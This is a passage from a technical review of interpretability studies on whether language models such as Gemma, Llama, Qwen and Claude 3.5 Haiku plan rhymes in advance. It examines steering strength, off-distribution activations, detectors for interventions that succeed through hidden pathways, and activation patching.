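An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version objected that the peak need not be where the model commits to a rhyme. Jacopin had picked features because they point at words, so adding one at the final token acts on the output directly, as in the first formula above. To test this, he replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and separately with ten random directions of the same length. The random features also had most of their effect at the final token. Each raised its own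 favourite word there in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen3, and the remaining draws showed no peak anywhere. But their effects were much smaller:

| Setup | Injected word, no intervention | Injected word, at its peak | Highest probability any random feature gave its own word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00000005 | 0.48 | 0.000004 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000001 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
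| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0000003 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

The location of the peak is therefore not evidence of planning, since injecting any direction has the most effect there. The height of the peak does depend on the feature, but on Qwen3 the chosen feature's effect was only four times that of the best random one. The Haiku sweep is more informative, because an effect common to all directions would have peaked at "starving".

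Jacopin might also have steered the line breaks with the wrong features. To check, he counted how many of the features active on the line breaks, on some mid-line tokens and at the end of the prompt had an output direction that points at the upcoming rhyme. On Gemma, none of the features active at the line breaks did, compared with 0.28% in mid-line. On Llama, 1.02% did at the line breaks and 2.06% in mid-line, and on Qwen3 the two rates were about equal. He used only one poem per setup, and the count would miss a plan stored in features that don't point at rhyme words.

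### When the model writes the whole line

When a prompt stops just before the rhyme word, the model has nothing left to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the entire fourth line. The line break is then the last token of the prompt, and an injection there could either bias the next word or change the plan for the line. If it only biases the next word, the injected word should appear at the start of the line, but if it changes the plan, that word or a rhyme for it should appear at the end.

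The injected word nearly always came at the start of the line, as in the earlier counts for Gemma and Llama. Across all four setups in this test, with suppression and injection together, it appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. For one poem, Gemma's most likely line changed from "Her heart was filled with doubt" to "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes in "-out".

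The table below shows how many sampled lines ended in the injected word's rhyme group, with and without the intervention. It also shows the median probability of the injected word in the last slot of the line when Jacopin steered at either the line break or the most effective token inside the line.

| Model and transcoder | Endings in the injected rhyme, no intervention | Same, steered at the line break | Injected word in the last slot, steered at the line break | Same, steered inside the line |
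|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 21 of 720 | 38 of 720 | 0.00007 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 0 of 720 | 0 of 720 | 0.000001 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 of 540 | 4 of 540 | 0.0006 | 0.999 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0 of 180 | 2 of 180 | 0.000003 | 0.009 |

The intervals around the first two counts overlap in every setup, and the one visible rise, on Gemma, disappears in a recount that excludes lines containing the injected word. Even without an injection, Gemma sometimes ended lines with words from the "around" rhyme group, as in "Her father was nowhere to be found", because "about" and "around" share a vowel. Jacopin calculates that the experiment would have detected redirected rhymes if they occurred in as few as 1.3% of lines in the most sensitive setup and 6.1% in the least sensitive.

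The injection could have spoiled its own test. Once the model has written "Around", it is composing a different sentence, and it may drop a plan to end on "around" because it has already used the word. For the last two columns of the table, which address this problem, Jacopin kept the words of the undisturbed line in place and measured how likely the injected word was in the final slot. Steering at the line break left that probability at its floor. In all 36 runs, the most effective position was inside the line, close to the slot. The steering also didn't simply break the models. On Gemma with the smaller transcoder, lines became shorter, from 7.4 words to 6.1, but the share that repeated a word three or more times barely changed.

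This pattern is characteristic of next-token bias. The effect is almost certain one token after the intervention and is gone by the rhyme, six words later. The word also appears wherever the researcher intervenes, rather than where the poem needs a rhyme. Haiku behaved differently under the corresponding intervention. In the lines that Lindsey and colleagues print, "green" comes at the end, as in "And all the world is wet and green", and never at the start. They print only a few successes, but next-token bias would not have produced those lines.

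### What the small models leave open

Jacopin writes that he failed to recover the Haiku mechanism, and he deliberately does not claim to have refuted it. He estimates that his models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and his results are not evidence about that model. His models also rhyme poorly. Gemma 2 2B never rhymed on a bare one-line prompt, but rhymed 78% of the time after a couplet had set the pattern.

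Jacopin's method of choosing features is a larger problem. He looked for directions that point at words, meaning directions with a large u_t · d, the quantity that makes an injection at the final token powerful. Lindsey and colleagues traced causes back from the output and found features at the line break that feed other features later. Jacopin's search would tend to miss such features.

The injected features also sit very late in the network. Gemma 2 2B numbers its layers from 0 to 25, and the "around" feature is in layer 22, so only three attention layers remain to carry its signal from the line break to the end of the line. With the larger Gemma transcoder, the injected feature is in layer 25, after the last attention layer, so injecting it at the line break can affect later positions only through the word the model writes next. The Llama feature has one attention layer left. In these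 setups, injection at the line break fails partly because so few attention layers remain. Two of Jacopin's other results make this less of a concern for Gemma. A feature in layer 16, with nine attention layers after it, also had its effect mainly at the final token. In a separate patching test, he replaced the line break's entire internal state without using any features, and this didn't redirect the rhyme either.

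Jacopin had read such a sweep differently in an earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026). There he reported the peak at the end of the prompt as a replication of the Haiku result and called the final token "the planning site". He used "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early, attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer reverses it. Like the Haiku curve, his was flat except for one spike, but his spike came right before the word about to be written instead of several words earlier.

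In July 2026, he added a correction to the paper. His experiments replicate the finding that a single position is effective, but not the location of that position, and the line break has no causal effect in these models. He now calls the final token a "commitment site". His code had also read the transcoder's input from the wrong side of the MLP. As a result, it had shown three rhyme features as active on Gemma's final token, but all three were exactly zero when he read them at the correct point. None of the paper's causal results depended on those readings. He also now treats the claim that commitment requires more than 16 layers as a hypothesis, and limits the claim that only cross-layer transcoders can reveal planning to a comparison with the six other methods he had tried.

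### Steering at the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues used a simpler intervention and compared two positions, the last word of a couplet's first line and the line break after it. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoder. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, and used 85 of them to compute steering vectors and 20 to test them. To steer a model from rhymes for "sick" to rhymes for "pain", they average the activations at one layer and one position over lines of each kind, and take

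s = 1.5 × (average over "pain" lines − average over "sick" lines)

They add s to the residual stream at that one token and let the model write the second line. Without steering, for example, Gemma2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. For most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and the effect there was slightly weaker than that of steering at the last word.

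Steering at the last word of the first line happens several words before the rhyme, which seems early enough to involve a plan. Maar and colleagues argue that if an early position held no planning representation, intervening there would not predictably change a later word. But at the last word of the first line, the model also represents what the second line must rhyme with, and it would do so whether or not it plans.

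Suppose a model improvises, choosing its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. The first line ends in "brick", but the steering vector has shifted the model's internal representation of "brick" toward words like "pain". When the model looks back for the sound to rhyme with, it finds the altered one and writes "rain". The researcher could have got the same result by typing "chain" in place of "brick", and nobody would count that as evidence of planning. A long distance between the intervention and the rhyme isn't evidence of planning either, because the model covers it in one step when it looks back.

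Improvisation and planning therefore predict the main result at the first line's last word equally well. Other studies suggest that many models do rely on that word. Ma and Rui found that every model they tested except Gemma-3-27B depends on the first line's rhyme word throughout the second line. Hanna and Ameisen report that Qwen-3 models often identify the rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead, as one would also expect if the models mostly keep a record of the sound.

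The line break is a better place to test for a plan, but it doesn't remove the confound. The line break may hold a copy of the rhyme sound, so steering there may change that copy instead of a plan. Maar and colleagues found signs of this duplication. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that matter for the rhyme attend to both the first line's last word and the line break from every token in the second line, but they usually contribute to the model's predictions only toward the line's end. Gemma3 27B still rhymed well when the researchers blocked attention to either position, but not when they blocked both. A model that improvised the rhyme would behave the same way if it had stored the sound in both places.

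Maar and colleagues also found evidence that the line break holds information stored for later use. They examined a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is like a transcoder but reconstructs activations instead of an MLP's output. In Gemma2 9B, the feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a couplet's first line, when a rhyme is still due. It is not active on the line break after the second line, although that line also ends in "-ight". If attention simply copied the sound of the latest word to whatever came next, the feature should be active on both line breaks. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active on line breaks at all, which is consistent with steering failing at that position.

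Steering toward a rhyme family targets a sound. To test whether the models plan a particular word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer them between "night" and "light" after a first line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so changing the model's representation of the sound can't favour either. They built the steering vector from couplets whose first lines strongly suggested one of the two words, and added it at the line break. The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma3 27B, less than for whole rhyme families. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models. Even the effect in Gemma3 27B is ambiguous, because first lines that strongly suggest "night" are probably about darkness or sleep, and the vector would carry that topic too.

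Model size doesn't fully explain whether steering at the line break works. Ma and Rui applied steering vectors to the largest model they had from each of three families. Steering at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B from about layer 30 but had no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly eight times the size of Gemma2 9B. Jacopin suggests that his models may be too small to plan, and that remains possible, but steering at the line break can also fail in a much larger model.

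The record problem affects the "green" experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku less than it affects steering toward a rhyme family. The first line ended in "grab it", and the injected feature stood for "green", which doesn't rhyme with it. If the injection had only changed the model's record of how the first line ended, an improvising model would have ended its line with a rhyme for "green", such as "seen" or "clean". Instead, the model ended it with "green". Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for other rhyme sounds at the line break, and an altered record could explain those results.

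## Injection strength and unnatural activations

An injection has a strength as well as a position, and its strength can determine whether the end of a line changes. Researchers plot this dependence as a dose-response curve, with the strength of the injection on the horizontal axis and the size of the effect, usually the probability of the injected word, on the vertical axis. The main reference point on the horizontal axis is the feature's natural value, the activation it reaches in texts where nobody intervenes.

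If injecting a feature has an effect at or below the feature's natural activation, the model's own activity could also produce that effect. An effect that appears only at several times that activation shows how the model behaves in a state it may never reach by itself. It can still show that the feature pushes toward a certain word, but it is weaker evidence that the feature does this when the model writes unaided.

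In a task outside poetry, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for antonyms are active in the model's middle layers on the last token before it answers. The researchers suppressed these features and injected synonym features, which they had found on an English prompt asking for a synonym of "small". The model then gave a synonym in the language of the question. They injected the synonym features at six times the activation these features reach on the synonym prompt, a strength they call unnatural. The effect set in at about four times, with little difference between the languages.

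Where the effect sets in depends on how far the new answer starts behind the old one. Let g be the antonym's lead over the synonym in the model's scores, and k the amount by which each unit of strength shrinks that lead. The synonym wins once

s > g / k

If k is constant, a crossover at 4 means that the natural dose closes only about a quarter of the gap. The crossover is compatible with several explanations. The prompt is still a request for an opposite, so the injected features may have to outweigh evidence that a real synonym prompt doesn't contain. The transcoder may also have captured only part of the model's representation of synonymy, so six times the captured part could be closer to the natural amount of the whole. Or the strong injection may reach the answer through a path that the model doesn't use for synonyms. The agreement between languages does support the claim that Lindsey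 and colleagues were testing, that the model uses the same features in all three.

Lindsey and colleagues saw the required strength vary in another experiment. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". When they replaced its features for Texas with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Some replacements needed a larger injection, and none of those represented a U.S. state. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the model's ongoing computation. The features for "green" may fit a couplet about a carrot equally badly, but the strength of that injection was not published, so we can't place it on a dose-response curve.

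### Thresholds and plateaus

Jacopin tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100, at every token of his prompts. The strength that worked best differed between the seven setups by a factor of 25:

| Model and the poem's own rhyme | Best strength | Probability of the injected word at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, "-out" | 25 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, "-ee" | 25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-ation", smaller transcoder | 25 | 0.009 |
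| Qwen3 0.6B, "-ation", larger transcoder | 10 | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, "-teen" | 5 | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, "-ation" | 2.5 | 0.0000008 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, "-teen" | 1 | 0.0000045 |

Some curves rose and levelled off, and others rose and then fell. In the last setup in the table, the injected word became less and less likely as the strength increased. Jacopin's earlier paper had used a strength of 10 throughout, which was the best choice for only one of the seven setups.

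These strengths can't be expressed as multiples of the features' natural values, because every feature that Jacopin steered was inactive at the token where the intervention worked. Any injection there exceeded the natural value of zero. The few activations he recorded elsewhere give some sense of scale. In the Qwen3 1.7B "-ation" setup, the injected feature's natural activation reached 1.69 on one mid-line token of the same prompt, so the best injection strength, 2.5, was about 1.5 times that value. The features for the poem's own rhyme reached at most 0.53 at the line breaks, where he clamped them to values between −0.5 and −100. In magnitude, the weakest clamp was about equal to that natural maximum, and the strongest was almost 190 times as large.

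Gemma's results show why a threshold or a plateau is not evidence of planning. At the final token of the prompt, the probability of "around" was 0.000000048 without an intervention, 0.457 at strength 10 and 0.482 at strength 25. Since probabilities can't exceed 1, they hide how hard the injection pushed. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), avoid this, because equal pushes produce equal steps on that scale:

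- no intervention: ln(0.000000048 / 0.999999952) ≈ −16.85
- strength 10: ln(0.457 / 0.543) ≈ −0.17
- strength 25: ln(0.482 / 0.518) ≈ −0.07

The first 10 units of strength added about 16.7, or 1.67 per unit. The next 15 units added about 0.1 in total, which is roughly 250 times less per unit. The following table compares the measurements with a constant push of 1.67 per unit:

| Strength | Log-odds under a constant push | Probability under a constant push | Measured probability |
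|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16.85 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000005 |
| 5 | −8.51 | 0.0002 | – |
| 8 | −3.51 | 0.03 | – |
| 10 | −0.17 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 3.16 | 0.96 | – |
| 25 | 24.85 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Under the constant push, the word's probability stays below 0.1% until nearly strength 6 and passes 95% at strength 12, although each unit of strength pushes the word by the same amount. Any steady push on a very unlikely word produces a threshold like this, and the threshold comes at a higher strength for less likely words. It is therefore not a sign that the model has switched from one plan to another.

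A constant push toward "around" alone cannot produce the plateau, since it would have made the word almost certain at strength 25. But ordinary properties of the model could produce it. The injected direction may also favour other words, such as "round". If one of them gains as much per unit of strength as "around" does, the two end up sharing the probability.

Normalisation could also flatten the curve. Before a model like Gemma scores its vocabulary, it rescales the final residual stream to a standard length. With h for the residual stream, d for the injected direction, u_t for the output direction of word t and c for a constant, the score is

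score(t) = c · u_t · (h + s d) / |h + s d|

At low strengths the score changes almost in proportion to s. Once s d is much longer than h, the rescaled state points almost entirely along d, and the score approaches c · u_t · d / |d|, which doesn't depend on s. If, for example, h and d are perpendicular and s d is as long as h at strength 2, the component of the rescaled state along d, as a fraction of its length, is s / √(s² + 4). This is 0.71 at strength 2, 0.98 at strength 10 and 0.997 at strength 25.

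Jacopin did not test either explanation, and Gemma's gain of 0.1 in log-odds between strengths 10 and 25 may not be real. The value at strength 10 comes from his earlier paper, and he reports that changes in the software running the model moved one of his Llama results from 0.777 to 0.687 with identical weights. That shift is 0.46 in log-odds, more than four times Gemma's gain.

His prompts stop just before the rhyme word, so planning can't explain the steep rise or the plateau. But a model that plans could give the same curve at the line break, because the injected word would first have to overtake the old plan and would gain little after replacing it. The shape of the curve therefore can't be used to tell planning from output bias.

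Strong injection alone doesn't produce Jacopin's effect, however. He injected the same features into a copy of Gemma with random weights and another with the trained weights shuffled. The injected word's probability rose by a factor of at most 3.5 in the random copy and 99 in the shuffled one, compared with almost 10 million in the trained model. The effect therefore depends on what the model has learned, though that may be only how to turn a direction into the next word.

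### What one unit of strength means

Each unit of strength adds one copy of the chosen direction, so the effect of a given strength depends on which direction the researcher chose. In the Qwen3 0.6B setup with the smaller transcoder, Jacopin raised the probability of the target word, "myself", to 3.5 times its baseline by injecting the top feature for an alternative rhyme group, and to 33,860 times its baseline by injecting the feature whose direction best matched the word. In the "-teen" setups, the broad feature did about three times better than the specific one.

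In a related comparison on Llama, he injected the features that a ranking rule had selected from a cross-layer transcoder. This raised the target word's probability by less than one in a million. After he corrected the rule, injection raised it by about 0.9. A researcher who reports one feature at one strength is reporting one result from a very wide range, and may have chosen it because it worked.

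Across the seven setups, the size of the effect varied more with the transcoder than with the model. The two setups with the highest probabilities used transcoders from one source, and the weakest setups used transcoders from another. Transcoders can scale their directions differently, and they divide the same information among different features, so strength 10 in one may not be equivalent to strength 10 in another.

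Steering vectors built without a transcoder have the same problem. Maar and colleagues steered rhymes in 23 open models by adding 1.5 times the difference between two average activations. Jacopin repeated their procedure on three models and found that the length of this difference was 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. He calls this a tenfold variation, but his figures span a factor of about 29. With the multiplier of 1.5, the added vectors are about 6, 17 and 174 units long.

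Steering also had opposite effects in the two models. In Llama 3.2 3B, Jacopin reproduced the original main effect, with steering cutting the share of lines that rhymed from 60% to 30%. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with a multiplier of 1 raised the share by 20 percentage points. The effects remained opposite when the added vectors were matched in length, so scale explains only part of the disagreement.

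A fixed multiplier is reasonable by one measure. The vector is the difference between two of the model's own averages, so a multiplier of 1 always moves the state by one natural difference between rhyme families, however long that difference is. But the formula above shows that an injected vector's effect depends on its length relative to the state it joins, which raw length ignores. If Gemma's residual stream is much longer than Llama's, a vector of length 174 may be a modest push in Gemma. Comparing models requires the ratio of the vector's length to the residual stream's or, better, a full curve for each model.

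A null result at one injection strength is limited evidence about planning, because a stronger injection might have had an effect. Steering at the line break had little effect in most of the 23 models, and some of those failures could be due to weak injection. The same multiplier worked at the last word of the first line in every model, so weak injection is unlikely to explain all the failures. However, the line break has its own steering vector, which may be shorter, so the same multiplier could produce a weaker injection there.

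### States the model would not reach

A strong injection can create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that no ordinary input would produce, and the model's response to it might have nothing to do with its usual processing. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that such states are common even without large multipliers.

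Grant and colleagues' simplest argument is geometric. Suppose that a model's activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Combining the first coordinate of one natural state, c + u, with the second coordinate of another, c + v, gives a state at distance √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre. If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), that distance is r√2, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. The new state is therefore unnatural, even though each of its coordinates comes from a natural state. The researchers prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinate axes always contains such combinations.

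They then measured divergence in language models for three methods:

- In mean-difference patching, the researcher adds the difference between two average activations, as Maar and colleagues did.
- In sparse-autoencoder reconstruction, the researcher replaces an activation with the autoencoder's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations in which some directions carry one variable, then swaps only those directions between two inputs.

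Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance the points in one cloud must move to match another. Their baseline was the distance between two sets of natural activations. All three methods produced distances above this baseline, including methods that changed the model's answers as intended. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't by itself make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

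They did not measure the kind of injection that planning studies rely on. They note in their introduction that some of the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues multiply feature values by up to 15, and that the resulting states could well diverge from natural ones. They don't specify which experiments did this or mention the couplet. Their remark is therefore only a reason for suspicion about the planning features.

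Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless divergence from pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless to a claim if it doesn't affect the rest of the model. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, where h is the natural part, and nothing downstream changes. Divergence is pernicious if it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but influences the output when the intervention turns it on.

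Their example is a small circuit with three units whose outputs add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two kinds of input. The researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
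| B, first kind, plus the average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both kinds of class-B input. On the first kind, it works only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input, but on the second it works through unit 1, which the model also uses for natural class-A inputs. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the circuit represents class A by the average difference, which would be wrong for half the inputs.

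A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the circuit, a separate context value normally has to exceed 1 before the circuit outputs a third class, C. With unit 3 active, that threshold falls to 0.75. The intervention seems to work as intended in contexts below 0.75 but produces a different answer just above it. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test interventions in many contexts and report any divergence that affects the rest of the model. For verse, a good new ending in one couplet is less reassuring than good endings from the same injection in many poems.

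Researchers have proposed an additional training objective to reduce the divergence between altered and natural activations. For each intervention, it averages natural activations in which the variables have the values the intervention is meant to create, then penalises the altered activation for its distance from that average. They added this penalty to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. At small weights, it reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In a small artificial task, a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to held-out classes.

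This remedy suits methods that learn a direction, because training can choose a different one. A transcoder feature's direction is fixed, so a researcher who injects it can change only the strength, the position and the layers. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that a smaller distance reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

### Right answers through the wrong mechanism

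Measuring divergence is easier than telling whether it matters. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software tool that measures how far a patched activation lies from natural ones, adjusting for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The tool classifies a distant activation as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if its effect is large. This rule is a poor fit for steering experiments, because a researcher who injects "green" wants a large effect. Any successful injection at an unusual strength would count as pernicious, even if it works through the model's normal mechanism.

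In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested detectors of interventions that succeed for the wrong reason. Nobody knows which interventions do so in an ordinary model, so Liu and Chen created known cases by planting wrong mechanisms in four open models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after sentence openings such as "The king from Paris said that".

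Each configuration contained 24 planted units, and each unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b)

Here x is the input to one of the model's MLPs at the last token, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any prompt in the benchmark. On those prompts every unit is zero, so the model answers exactly as it did before. An intervention that pushes u · x above b turns the unit on, which changes the answer. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the units enabled and again with them disabled. If an intervention gave the intended answer only with the units enabled, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

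They planted four kinds of pathway. The first three put neurons outside their natural range, either by adding new neurons that are normally silent or by driving one or 64 existing neurons too strongly. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unnatural.

Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ranges below cover the averages for both tasks and all four models.

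| Detector | Neurons outside their natural range | Every neuron within its natural range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local region of natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
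| The same, after projecting onto nearby natural activations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The two distances in the first rows measure the altered activation itself. As detectors, they often did worse than guessing, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The third detector, an algorithm that Grant and colleagues had proposed, worked on some tasks but was unreliable when the planted pathway stayed within natural ranges.

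Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at what happens after the intervention. It reruns the model while clamping every later neuron to the range that the neuron keeps on natural inputs with the same answer, then calculates how much of the margin between the two answers disappears:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|

LD is the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after the intervention, LD_clamped is that difference after clamping, and the denominator is the typical size of the difference on natural prompts. If the answer stays the same after clamping, HPC is near zero. The method works well when the pathway pushes single neurons out of range. Pathways that keep neurons in range remain an open problem, particularly for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, where no detector was reliably better than guessing.

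These experiments also show how an intervention comes to use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained planted units, and the training learned to use them. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons out of range, the units supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of the successes. Liu and Chen also trained DAS before planting the units, then applied the learned direction at 0.2 to 4 times its natural size. Between 31% and 77% of those successes still relied mainly on the planted units. That direction had not been optimised to use them, so overshooting alone can activate a pathway that lies along it. On the agreement task the shares were much lower, between about 2% and 24%, probably because the model's own signal is stronger there.

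On the pronoun task in GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of DAS successes that relied on out-of-range planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. A version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the model's genuine signal succeeded less often under the penalty, but nearly all of its remaining successes still used the planted units.

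### How common hidden pathways are

Researchers argued about this before anyone had built such a benchmark. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) started the argument by describing an illusion in which a patch works through a component that ordinary inputs never vary. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, disputing how often such cases occur in practice. As Grant and colleagues point out, changing a component that never varies naturally always produces an off-distribution activation, so the dispute is partly about how much such activations matter.

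Liu and Chen found some support for each side. In the models with planted pathways, they prevented DAS from using the model's genuine signal. For the three kinds of pathway that push neurons out of range, DAS still succeeded on roughly 8% to 26% of the pronoun examples, and in most of those successes it relied mainly on planted units. This reproduces the illusion in models where the answer is known. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, they excluded only the strongest component of the activations and the direction DAS had learned on its own. DAS then succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range. The likeliest explanation is that the genuine signal is spread over more directions than they excluded, which fits Wu's side of the argument.

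Standard interventions in the unmodified models also rarely relied on out-of-range activity. At most 0.8% of their successes depended strongly on it. For mean-difference patching the figure was at most 0.2%, although Liu and Chen had applied that method at up to five times the natural difference, so large multipliers do not lead to hidden pathways by default.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the restricted form of DAS at the final token produced successes with the same signature as the planted pathways. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes had this signature when Liu and Chen excluded one component. They call these successes candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm that the model doesn't use the mechanism, and later layers may have compensated for the clamping.

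To check what this search could miss, they also ran it on models with planted pathways. It caught 80% to 94% of the successes that came through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within it. Finding nothing in an unmodified model is therefore much stronger evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of their natural range than against pathways that don't.

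### What this means for planning features

The same doubt applies to planning features. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" at the line break of the carrot couplet, the injection might have activated a pathway that Claude 3.5 Haiku never uses when it writes verse, and that pathway might have produced the line ending in "green". None of the detectors has been applied to this case, and Hidden-Pathway Contribution can't handle it in its present form, because it requires a choice between two answers and clamps neurons only at the final token. An injection at the line break takes effect several words later, through attention.

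How much an unnatural activation matters depends on the claim. The experiment supports the claim that a representation of "green" at the line break is enough to make the model end the line on that word, even if the state was unnatural. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku ordinarily chooses its rhymes this way would take more evidence to support. The first claim could be true and the second false if the injection induced planning or activated a hidden pathway. Induced planning uses machinery for preparing a line that the model may also use at other times, whereas a hidden pathway may have no role in its ordinary writing.

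The evidence from planted models gives some reason to think that the couplet result does not come from a hidden pathway. DAS found such pathways most readily when Liu and Chen trained it to produce a particular answer, whereas the transcoder learned its features by reproducing the MLPs' output and was not trained to change the end of a line. Suppression moved the ending to "habit", the attribution graph's other candidate, which makes that result even harder to attribute to a hidden pathway and also hard to attribute to collateral damage.

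But researchers also search, though less systematically than a training algorithm. They choose features, positions and strengths, and usually publish the combinations that worked. For each setup, Jacopin reports the best of eight strengths at the best of 20 to 32 positions, and he shows in the same paper that the choice of feature can change the result by four orders of magnitude. A search over so many combinations can find an unusual route to the target even if each combination was reasonable to try. He reports the whole grid and the random controls, so readers can check for this.

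Keeping every feature at its natural value wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose we take the value that the "green" feature reaches in a poem about green things and inject it after a line about a carrot. The feature would stay within its natural range, but it might be combined with other features in a way that never occurs in ordinary text, as in the disc example, where two natural coordinates formed an unnatural combination. Detectors miss this kind of divergence most often. Replacing activations with others that the model produced itself removes the arbitrary choice of strength, but it can create the same kind of mismatch.

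A dose-response curve at the line break would still help. Injecting "green" at increasing strengths, starting well below its value in the poem where Lindsey and colleagues found it, would show whether the model ends its line on "green" at a strength it produces itself. Injecting random directions of equal length at the same strengths would show how much of the effect any disturbance could cause. If "green" appears only at many times its natural value, the injection would mainly show how the model reacts to an extreme state. An effect near the natural value would make a hidden pathway less likely, although the model could still be planning toward a word it would never have chosen on its own.

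## Swapping in activations the model produced itself

A researcher who injects a feature has to choose the feature and its strength, and either choice can decide the result. Activation patching removes both choices. It replaces the model's activation on one text, the recipient, with the activation from the matching place in the model's run on another text, the donor. The donor determines the direction and size of the change, so a badly chosen feature or a strength set too low can't explain a null result.

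In verse, the obvious swap is between two poems with different rhymes. If the activations at the line break encode the rhyme the model is writing toward, replacing them with those from the other poem should make the next line end on the other poem's rhyme.

### What a patch brings with it

The activation at a line break can hold the topic, the metre and the likely first word of the next line as well as any plan, and patching the whole state copies all of it. As Jacopin points out, if the two poems are unrelated, a changed rhyme might only show that the patch brought in the other poem's context. Using a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the word that sets the rhyme, avoids this problem because the patch then changes only what follows from that word.

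A minimal pair doesn't remove the mismatch with the surrounding text. Suppose the donor's first line ends in "joy" and the recipient's in "bliss". After the patch, the activation at the line break reflects "joy", but the word just before it is still "bliss". The model produces the activation at the line break and the one at "bliss" by itself, but never together. The disc described by Grant and colleagues has a similar problem, with two natural coordinates forming an unnatural point. Here the mismatch is between token positions instead of coordinates.

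Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this mismatch also affects what a patch measures. A simple function illustrates their argument. Let a be the activation at the line break, b the state of the rest of the model, and let the score of some rhyme word be

f(a, b) = αa + βb + γab

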